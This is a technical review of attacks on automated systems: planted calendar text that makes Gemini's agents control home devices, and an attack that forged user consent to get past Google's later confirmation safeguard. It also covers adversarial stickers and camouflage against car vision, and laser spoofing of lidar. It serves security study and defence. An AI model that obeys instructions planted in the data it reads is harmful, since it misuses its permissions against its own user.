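A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the calendar entries as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and computes its reply from the whole sequence. Developers can label the calendar entries as data, but the labels are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Training makes a model more likely to follow the right parts of the sequence, but it does not give the software a fixed rule about which parts may contain commands.

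The wording also doesn't determine whether text is an instruction. "Move the meeting to three" is an instruction when the user types it and information when it appears in a colleague's e-mail, unless the user has asked the assistant to do whatever the e-mail requests. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, in which planted text influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it. This happens because, once the text is in the agent's context (the material the model is working from), the agent no longer distinguishes sources that have that right from sources that don't.

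Databases have a related flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trace both flaws to a failure to separate instructions from data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate channel for data. Brodt and colleagues also note that SQL injection usually damages only the database, whereas planted text can make the assistant misuse any permission it has.

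### Why the command had to wait

In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans how to meet each request and passes the work to specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home. According to Nassi and colleagues, each agent's context was private and only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent, even if an invitation's title contained instructions to do so.

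The calendar agent still had to return its results, which carried the planted text into the orchestrator's context. The attack then relied on delay, because some assistants fix their plan before they read any outside material, a defence known as plan-then-execute. If the user asks about appointments, the assistant plans to read the calendar, and an instruction in an event title to open a window comes too late to change that plan.

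When the user says "thanks", a new turn starts and the orchestrator plans again. The planted text is now part of the conversation and presents the thanks as a cue for the device command, so the command appears to follow from what the user just said. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique, called delayed tool invocation, before the calendar study.

### How the researchers rated the risk

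Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each threat and kept the highest rating. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. They then used a matrix to combine impact and likelihood into a risk level.

As the paper describes it, the calendar attack scores 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity (at any time), 2 for knowledge (an e-mail address), 3 for preparation (less than a day) and 2 for user interaction (a routine question). The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The paper rates the attack on the window as a critical risk and those on the boiler and lights as high risks. The window has the top rating because someone could photograph the occupant through it,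 which is a privacy risk. The risk of burglary alone would have put it one level lower. Ten of the 14 threats are high or critical, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

They then estimated the risk remaining with five defences in place: isolation between agents, checks on inputs and outputs, a comparison with a run that leaves out the external data, user confirmation, and a ban on chaining tools. They judged that an attacker would need expert skills, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. The likelihood falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, which is "unlikely". The window becomes a medium risk, and the boiler and lights become low risks.

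That improvement is fragile because the "unlikely" band ends at 1.2. One more point on any of five factors would raise the average to 1.33 and make the window a high risk. The sixth factor, opportunity, already has the maximum score of 3. The scores for the defended system are also estimates, since the researchers did not build and attack it.

### Google's repair and the attack that got past it

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In its reply, printed with the paper, Google says it introduced explicit approval for risky operations (including device control), tightened its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. Google calls the attacks "theoretical" in the reply, although the researchers had filmed them.

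Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists confirmation and classifiers among five layers of defence. Nassi and colleagues say that these layers were either ineffective or not yet in place during their study. According to a Google help page, Gemini now displays a notice that it has excluded content for security reasons if it flags some of a user's messages or documents as suspicious.

SafeBreach, the security company that employs Yair, one of the three researchers, then tested the repaired assistant. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026) describes an attack through message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, which works whatever the victim's calendar settings are. The old delayed command failed every time, but Gemini would still open the window if it had just asked for permission and the user had answered "yes". SafeBreach inferred from this that the new safeguard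 compared the assistant's last output with the user's last reply.

The new attack forged that exchange. The planted text made Gemini ask for permission in a form that the user would either not hear or not understand, next to a harmless question. When the user answered the harmless question, the safeguard apparently accepted the answer as consent. SafeBreach again controlled household devices. It also stored a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task, neither of which had worked with the earlier technique. This attack is also level 3, again with no success rate for the bypass. SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attack.

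The result casts doubt on the estimate of the remaining risk but doesn't directly refute it, because Google's defences were not necessarily the five that Nassi and colleagues had assumed. But SafeBreach got past Google's defences by trial and error, less than two months after Google's statement of 26 June about the repair. If the new attack scores 0, the hardest possible value, for both expertise and preparation time, and keeps the old scores for the other four factors, the average is 10/6, or 1.67. That counts as "moderately likely" and makes the window a high risk.

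### The stages of a longer attack

Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi, call prompts that behave like malware "promptware". They divide such attacks into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe ordinary intrusions. The calendar attack includes five of these stages.

| Stage | What happens | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | Gemini reads the title of the invitation |
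| Privilege escalation | The text gets past a restriction | The delayed command avoids the barrier between agents |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model explore what it can reach | Absent, since the attacker chose the device in advance |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one exchange | The invitation stays in the calendar, and later questions can retrieve it |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | Absent |
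| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or users | It passes from the calendar agent to the home agent |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The window opens |

The term "privilege escalation" only loosely describes this attack, because Brodt and colleagues equate it with jailbreaking. Opening a window is a legitimate request that Gemini should not refuse, so the attacker only had to make the command seem to come from the user. Many attacks on smart homes would probably work the same way, because a harmful device command can be identical to a useful one.

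The paper analyses 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. Nine attacks, including this one, reached five stages, and none went further. This trend may not hold more widely, because the researchers chose prominent cases and elaborate attacks tend to become prominent. The calendar attack is the only one of the 36 for which they list control of household devices as an outcome. Data theft was the most common outcome, so the figures mostly describe digital threats.

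### Filters, confirmation and limits on tools

Filters are the easiest defence to add because they check incoming text without changing the rest of the assistant. Brodt and colleagues rate the upkeep of filters as high because attackers keep finding new wording. SecurityWeek reports that in Google DeepMind's research, attacks that adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google wrote in April 2026 that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside. Filters are still worth having, and one did stop SafeBreach's attack, but new wording may get through.

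Asking the user to confirm an action can stop planted text as well as spoofed speech, but SafeBreach's attack shows that planted text can change or disguise the request if the model words it. A fixed message on the phone's screen, which names the device and requires a tap, should prevent this because the model can't influence it. However, the user then has to look at the phone, which makes a voice assistant much less useful while driving or cooking. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, since it relies on the user to notice the attack.

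Limits on tools don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. Under one such rule, an assistant that has read outside material may not start another agent without approval. This limit must last as long as the planted text stays in the conversation, because an attacker can delay the command until a later turn. A user who asks about the day's meetings and then asks for the lights to be turned on would therefore have to approve the second request. Nassi and colleagues propose a more selective check, in which the assistant works out what it would do with and without the outside material and asks for approval only if the results differ. This would catch a planted command to open a window when the user says "thanks", but it would also flag a legitimate request to turn on the heating an hour before the first appointment, since the time depends on the calendar.

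A stricter design uses one model for the user's requests and another for untrusted text. Brodt and colleagues classify this as prevention, whereas they say filters and confirmation only make attacks less likely or less harmful. They also find that separating the models requires a redesign and makes conversation less flexible, and they conclude that every method that prevents attacks substantially reduces usability.

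An easier defense is to withhold the dangerous tools so that planted text cannot trigger them, and Google had already done some of this. *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quoted Google's warning that home controls were for convenience only and that Gemini could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. The list did not mention windows.

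## Stickers and posters against traffic sign recognition

Traffic signs give instructions to road users, and they stand beside public roads, where anyone can put a sticker on them. Traffic sign recognition uses a camera behind the windscreen and a learned component to identify signs, and usually shows them to the driver on the dashboard. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, in this case a sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. Printed patterns can also mislead lane keeping from the road surface or carry written commands to vision-language models. Signs were among the first targets, and researchers have since tried attacks on sign recognition in cars from several manufacturers.

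### The sticker experiments

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make image classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In one attack, they covered the sign with a full-size poster of a stop sign that had a faint pattern added. In another, they put black and white stickers on the sign, some of which looked like graffiti, which most people ignore. Like Athalye and colleagues, they searched for a pattern that works on average across viewing conditions. They used photographs of real signs from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. The search also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

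The team attacked two research models it had built. LISA-CNN, a network with only four layers, classifies 17 common American signs. GTSRB-CNN classifies German signs, with American stop signs swapped in. The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. LISA-CNN labelled both the poster and an abstract arrangement of stickers as a 45 mph limit every time. The graffiti version worked from 10 of the 15 positions. Stickers designed for GTSRB-CNN made it label the stop sign as a speed limit of 80 from 12 positions. The team also filmed the signs with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph. In that test, the abstract stickers produced the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of sampled frames for LISA-CNN and 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN.

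This is level 2 evidence. The car only carried the phone, and the researchers didn't test a car's own sign recognition. The attack used the models' weights, and the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classification. With a partly random crop, the stickers produced the chosen label less often, in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Both models still gave a wrong answer in at least 90% of cases.

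Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that a sign classifier alone is of little use to a car, which needs a detector to find the sign in a whole scene before labelling it. They ran the original pictures and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector draws a box around each object, and the box rarely fits exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage slightly shifted each time. The classifiers had also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few altered pixels matter a lot. However, nobody had designed the stickers to fool a detector, so the test showed only that this attack did not transfer. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

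The sticker team answered with an attack designed for a detector. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, chose YOLO v2, which divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. One confident box is enough to reveal the sign, so the search minimised

max P(stop sign in box b), taken over all boxes b.

At each step it targeted whichever box was most confident. It also varied the sign's size and position in the scene to handle the shifting boxes. The posters hid the sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, while the stickers hid it in 85% indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The posters also hid it from Faster R-CNN, a detector they were not designed for, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. The experiments covered distances up to 30 feet and did not include moving vehicles, which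 were left to later work, so this is also level 2.

Many later papers kept using the old classifiers. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became standard models for studying attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) still used GTSRB-CNN, with altered signs printed on A4 paper. A high success rate against a classifier from 2017 is very little evidence that an attack would work on a car built in 2024.

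### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. At least 13 of those 15 brands offer camera-based sign recognition. The paper does not report which car gave which result, partly because of an agreement with the manufacturers.

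Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one car did both), giving five functions to attack. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the three attacks because the code was not public, and computed patches for each on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. That gave six patches per function, or 30 combinations of patch and function. All were transfer attacks, because the cars' software is closed. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on a sunny car park roof. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

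| Car | Function | Patches that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign after it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The patch had no effect in any run for 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving C2, stop sign recognition failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models.

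One of those two patches came from the 2018 method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three (18.9%). The method with the highest rate (89.8%) failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. On this evidence, a transfer rate between research models barely helps predict which patch will work on which car.

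With only three runs per combination, a patch that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight, so some combinations with no recorded successes may occasionally succeed. The low overall success rate is more reliable because it is based on 84 failed runs across five functions. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed, and light strongly affects these attacks.

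The result is at level 3 because two patches reliably disabled a function of a commercial product. It concerns the display, and nobody tested whether a car would drive through a junction. In these cars, the driver can still see the sign.

### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspect that many attacks failed because of a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these cars kept it until they passed the sign's position.

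With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one correct detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has 20 chances to detect a sign on its approach, and that each outcome is independent of the others. If a hiding attack succeeds 90% of the time at each moment, its chance of lasting the whole approach is

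0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so it works in about 12% of passes. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment works in about 88%:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Independence is a strong assumption, because successive frames look much alike and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the 20 moments would count as one and the rates would return to 90% and 10%. The rates for a real car presumably lie between these and the rates calculated under independence.

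The paper's own metrics use the same reasoning but let the success rate vary with distance. They divide the detection distance d into n segments and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in segment i in which the attack succeeds. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, each segment contains d/(nvt) moments. The system-level success rates are then

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt) for hiding attacks, and

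SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt) for appearing attacks,

where ∏ means multiplying over all segments.

Wang and colleagues applied the metrics by filming printed attacks outdoors at up to 30 metres and feeding the images to research detectors. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. With full knowledge of the model, the 2018 method hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres, where the detector would have caught it. The other two methods succeeded in 87.1% and 47.5% of frames, with SysHA of 45.1% and 5.2% respectively. In transfer attacks on six other detectors, the three methods averaged 39.1% of frames and a SysHA of 12.6%.

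The choice of metric can also reverse a comparison. One of the three methods has both a hiding and an appearing version. With full knowledge of the model, the hiding version fooled about three times as many frames, but its system-level rate was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version. The gap was wider in transfer attacks, at 12.4% and 64.2%. Refining appearing attacks may therefore bring little benefit at the system level. One refinement raised the share of fooled frames from under 70% to over 80%, but the system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

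These figures depend heavily on t, and the car tests showed only that t is at most one second. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If memorising a sign takes a full second, that leaves about two moments, and a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each one succeeds in 79% of passes. If a single frame is enough, at 20 frames a second, there are about 45 moments and the attack succeeds in 1% of passes.

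SysHA may also understate the danger for a car that brakes by itself. It counts the attack as a failure if the car detects the sign even a few metres before passing it, but at 30 mph a car braking hard needs about 13 metres to stop. If only the stretch beyond 15 metres counts, the formula gives the 2018 method a success rate of 85% when memorising the sign takes a second, compared with 15% over the full 30 metres. When one frame is enough to memorise the sign, the rate is about 4% even on the shorter stretch. The original definition is reasonable for a dashboard warning, although a late warning is of limited use there too.

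Memorisation also cannot explain all the failed attacks. C1, the only car without it, resisted all six patches, and the only function the attacks fooled belongs to a car that has it. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor, which seems about right. The cars' detectors may also differ too much from the research detectors for most patches to transfer.

Their car tests covered only hiding attacks, so they did not test the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does, using printed images from a text-to-image (T2I) generator. The researchers drove two commercial cars past each image ten times, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of all runs. This level 3 result fits the prediction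 well, but it covers only two cars on one sunny afternoon. An attacker could presumably get the same result with an ordinary counterfeit sign, so the threat is new only insofar as people do not recognise the printed image as a sign.

### Patches and camouflage in 2026

Newer work also tries to hide other road users from driving detectors. Some driving systems combine the images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of numerical features that describes the surroundings from above. A small patch does little against these systems because it is visible from only some angles. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead covered an entire car with a printed pattern.

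Their method compares two simulated scenes, one with the car and one without it, that are otherwise identical. It adjusts the car's surface to make the features of the two scenes as similar as possible, so that the car leaves little trace in the grid. Since the car accounts for only about 3% of the grid, changes elsewhere outweigh its effect unless the comparison is restricted to the car's surroundings. In simulation, the detector's average precision for cars (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false alarms) was 0.618 with normal paint. Camouflage designed by comparing the whole grid lowered it only to 0.612, while the restricted version lowered it to 0.191.

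Lyu and colleagues then stuck the printed camouflage on a full-size Audi and photographed it with a rig of six cameras. The research model they had used to design the pattern failed to detect the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the cases in which it had detected the normally painted one. On three other models the average was 51.18%, compared with about 36% for the best earlier camouflage. A detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped the car sufficiently, so the models may have found some of the "undetected" cars slightly out of place, and a planner might still have braked for them.

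Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, returned to small patches and tried to make them transfer better between detectors. They computed each patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector during the search, and tested it on a third detector, SSD. On a standard set of photographs, SSD's mean average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 100, was 52.1 with a plain white patch and 32.1 with the adversarial one, so the pattern lowered the score by 20 points beyond the effect of covering part of the object. SSD's score fell to 21.0 when SSD replaced Faster R-CNN in the search, but only to 30.7 when it was added to the other two detectors. They also printed patches and photographed them on vehicles and people. The paper shows pictures of missed detections from these tests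 but gives no success rate.

Both groups fed their images to research detectors that were not connected to a tracker or brakes, and neither tested a complete vehicle. Both papers are at level 2, but the camouflage paper is much stronger because it measured its physical results. Its attack is very conspicuous and mainly endangers the people in the camouflaged car.

### Maps, memory and retraining

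A stored map of signs would give the car something to check the camera against. It is unclear how many manufacturers use one this way. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including all the brands they tested, use anything but cameras to recognise signs. Maps also cannot explain the failed attacks in their study, because the test signs had just been put up on a car park roof and were not on any map.

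A car that checks signs against a map needs a rule for when the map and the sign recognition system disagree. If the car accepts a sign from either source, stickers cannot hide a mapped stop sign, but a fake sign can still fool the car. If both sources must agree, the car ignores fake signs, but it also ignores genuine temporary signs at roadworks, and stickers can again hide a stop sign. For stop signs, the more cautious reading is probably best, because a fake would cause only an unnecessary stop. On a motorway, a false 5 km/h limit could be dangerous, so trusting the map might be better. None of the experiments above tested a map check, so these conclusions rest on reasoning alone.

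Memory defends against hiding attacks but helps appearing attacks, because a single detection is enough for the car to accept a sign. A designer could require several detections instead. If the car needs five detections in the same 20 independent moments, an appearing attack with a 10% chance per moment works in about 4% of passes instead of 88%. However, a hiding attack with a 90% chance per moment works in 96% instead of 12%, because the real sign rarely gets five detections. No threshold can stop both attacks, as the real sign and the fake are each detected 10% of the time. The five-detection rule is more effective against less reliable hiding attacks, and one with a 50% chance per moment succeeds in fewer than 1% of passes.

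Simple image filters gave mixed results as defenses against the vehicle camouflage. In simulation, heavy blurring raised the detector's score under attack from 0.191 to 0.283 and barely lowered its score on normal cars. Strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered the score under attack to 0.113.

Adversarial training did better. Lyu and colleagues retrained their models on 500 simulated images of the camouflaged car, and the main model's score rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its normal level. A smaller version rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for the car in normal paint. The test used the same camouflage as the training, and one retrained model detected the camouflaged car better than it had originally detected the normal one. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra training on this particular car in this simulator. An attacker could also compute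 a new pattern against the retrained model, but the paper reports no test of that.

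## Laser spoofing of lidar

An attacker can use a laser to send false echoes to a car's lidar. The car may then brake for an obstacle that isn't there or fail to detect a pedestrian.

### How a false echo becomes a point

A lidar fires a short infrared pulse and measures the time Δt until the reflection returns. The light has travelled to the object and back, so the distance is

d = cΔt/2,

where c, the speed of light, is about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. An echo after 100 nanoseconds therefore means that the object is 15 metres away. The direction of the pulse supplies the rest of the position. The VLP-16, a spinning lidar that most of the early studies attacked, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles and measures every 0.2° as it turns. That gives up to 28,800 points per turn, which together form a point cloud.

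The lidar's receiver accepts any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength. If an attacker's pulse arrives 40 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 6 metres away, even on an empty road.

An attacker who sends each pulse back can't create a point closer than their own position, because the light needs time to reach them and return. But early spinning lidars fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the next ones and send returns before those pulses arrive. This puts false points directly in front of the car.

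### Sixty points that passed for a car

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried laser spoofing against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Apollo divides a top-down view of the area around the car into a grid of 512 × 512 cells and describes the lidar points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count and average height. A neural network then gives each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle and a confidence score. Ordinary code joins the likely cells into clusters, discards clusters with low confidence, draws a box around each remaining cluster and tracks the boxes over time.

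The team could reliably place about 60 false points, whereas a real car nearby can return a thousand. Replaying recorded false points didn't produce an obstacle, and neither did moving them to 100 different angles or arranging them in 100 random patterns. The researchers then treated the problem as a search for an adversarial example. They rotated the group of false points, moved it and changed its height to minimise

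Σ (1 − P × O) × G, summed over all cells,

where O is the obstacle probability, P is the confidence score and G is a weight that is largest at the spot where the attacker wants the obstacle. The search often got stuck, so they started it from many positions. With 60 points, it then produced a false obstacle in about 75% of cases, and Apollo classified every one as a vehicle.

So few points were enough partly because the grid discards most of the information about height, and the network treated reflections from the road as parts of an object. One false obstacle contained 283 points, of which 20 were injected and the rest came from the ground. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) exploited the fact that detectors have to recognise real cars that return few points because they are distant or partly hidden. An attacker can copy such a sparse pattern, place it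 just ahead of the victim and fool the detector without knowing anything about the model.

The 2019 experiments injected points into a stationary VLP-16 indoors, from just over 10 metres away, which is level 2. The researchers then added the points to road data recorded with a different lidar, so the false obstacles are only level 1. In Apollo's simulator, the car stopped from 43 km/h within a second. That requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide, and the simulator has no physics engine. The result therefore shows Apollo's driving decision, but a real car could not have carried it out exactly.

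### Making real objects disappear

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that hid objects by exploiting two ordinary processing rules. When several echoes of one pulse return, a lidar normally keeps the strongest. The lidar and the driving software also delete points very close to the sensor, since these often come from rain or the car's own roof. The VLP-16 lidar discards points within 40 cm, and the Apollo driving software discards points within 90 cm of this sensor. The attacker sends a strong echo that appears to come from inside this zone. The lidar keeps it instead of the weaker echo from a pedestrian, and a filter then deletes it, so the detector receives neither.

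An attack that covers an angle Δθ removes the lidar points from a strip 2d sin(Δθ/2) wide at distance d. At 10 metres, a 5° attack clears a strip 87 cm wide, which can hide a pedestrian. Cao and colleagues cleared up to 45° indoors. Outdoors, the attack worked from up to 10 metres away, but it removed fewer points as the distance grew, and fewer by day than at night. They drove a car with a VLP-16 lidar on its roof towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, starting 5 metres away, while a camera-guided turret kept the laser on the lidar. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases and all of them in 83.6%.

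These physical tests are level 2, but the driving system's reaction was only simulated. In the simulation, Apollo hit obstacles that were hidden for as little as 40% of the journey while it accelerated to 32 km/h. When an obstacle reappears at distance d, a car with speed v and deceleration a can stop in time only if d > v²/(2a). The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. At 32 km/h, with hard braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 5.6 metres. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in its region, but the outdoor attacks did not always do so.

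The 2024 survey *Navigating Threats* describes PLA-LiDAR, another laser attack from 2023, which can hide or create objects by injecting points with a chosen shape and position. The attacker's device has to synchronise with the lidar, as in the two attacks by Cao's teams.

### Random timing and coded pulses

Newer lidars are much harder for an attacker to synchronise with. Many randomly vary the timing of their pulses slightly, and some code their pulses so that they can recognise their own echoes. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but researchers had already proposed them as defences against spoofing.

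In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine old and new lidars. With better equipment they could inject more than 6,000 points, compared with about 200 in earlier work, and could draw recognisable cars and people. But they could place a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. Newer sensors resist the attack because they randomise the timing of their pulses. A random shift of up to 100 nanoseconds per pulse scatters false points meant for one distance over 15 metres.

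The alternative, high-frequency removal, needs no prediction. The laser fires much faster than the lidar, so at least one false pulse arrives during almost every measurement. The lidar then records points at random distances instead of at the real object's distance. The attack removed over 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. These tests used stationary sensors at up to 10 metres, which is again level 2. The effect on driving was tested only in simulation.

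Random timing therefore prevents an attacker from making a particular object appear, but not from hiding a real one. How well it prevents false obstacles in general is less clear. The 2023 paper warns that the new features may protect less than expected, while a later paper from the same group calls random timing an effective defence against synchronised injection.

Pulse coding did more against removal. The lidar apparently sends two pulses with a varying gap between them and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. High-frequency removal got past this check just 2.1% of the time. However, the lidar has to tolerate a small timing error Tα, and a stream of attack pulses spaced TA apart can match the gap by chance, with probability

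min(1, Tα/TA).

One attempt in ten succeeds if the attack pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, and every attempt succeeds if they are closer together than the tolerance. This is a hypothesis, because manufacturers don't publish their codes, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, found that more frequent pulses did remove more points.

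Faster firing also overheats the laser, making its pulses weaker than the genuine echoes. The 2025 attack avoided this by firing fast only while the lidar scanned the object to be hidden, letting the laser cool in between. This requires knowing only roughly where the lidar is pointing. From 2 metres away, the attack removed all the points in the target area on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the XT32, both of which use coded pulses. The earlier attack had removed at most about 20% on either. A more complex code would be harder to match, but it would take more pulses, and manufacturers have to keep the total power safe for people's eyes.

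### A car at 60 km/h

Until 2025, published tests had spoofed lidars from at most 15 metres away and on cars moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a spoofer that locates a lidar by its infrared light, and aimed it at an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a closed road at up to 60 km/h, with a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The team tested two newer lidars, each with its own learned detector. They used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon and the new attack against the AT128. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h, and the paper gives only one set of figures without an attack.

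| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The result for the Horizon is strong. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away. The AT128 result is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Between 20 and 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it, and at under 10 metres it missed them less often under attack. The attack had a clear effect beyond 30 metres, but at 30 metres the car still has about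 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds, before it must start braking. The paper attributes the drop at short range to the spoofer failing to pick up some of the lidar's pulses, but the detector was so poor that the test can't show how well the attack worked there.

The team also injected a false wall into the data of a VLP-32c, an older lidar with a fixed firing pattern. When the vehicle was travelling at 60 km/h, the wall contained about 1,000 points on average at 20 to 30 metres ahead.

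No driving software controlled the car in these high-speed tests. To test the attacks on driving software, the researchers used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c, driven by the open-source system Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under high-frequency removal, it ran into the inflatable car in a test limited to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The paper doesn't report how many times either test was repeated.

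These are the only experiments described here in which a whole driving system reacted to the laser on a real road. They are level 2 because the lidars were commercial components but the vehicle was a research platform. It is reasonable to infer a crash at 60 km/h from the two sets of tests, but nobody has demonstrated one. The researchers informed companies that use lidar in automated cars and acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own defences.

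*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware hidden inside the lidar, describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact. The 2025 tests weaken that claim because high-frequency removal needs no synchronisation and the tracking worked at 60 km/h. But the test road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the lidar's height. Their equipment cost about $14,000, most of it for general laboratory instruments that cheaper ones could partly replace.

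### The sensor's weakness and the model's

The 2019 attack needed a flaw in the learned detector, because 60 points don't look much like a car. An attacker with 6,000 points can reproduce the shape of a car, which even a perfect detector would report. Removal attacks delete or scatter the points before the detector receives them. In the Autoware tests, the software grouped points by distance using a hand-written method, so these tests, which are the best evidence of a whole vehicle reacting, are not evidence about a learned component.

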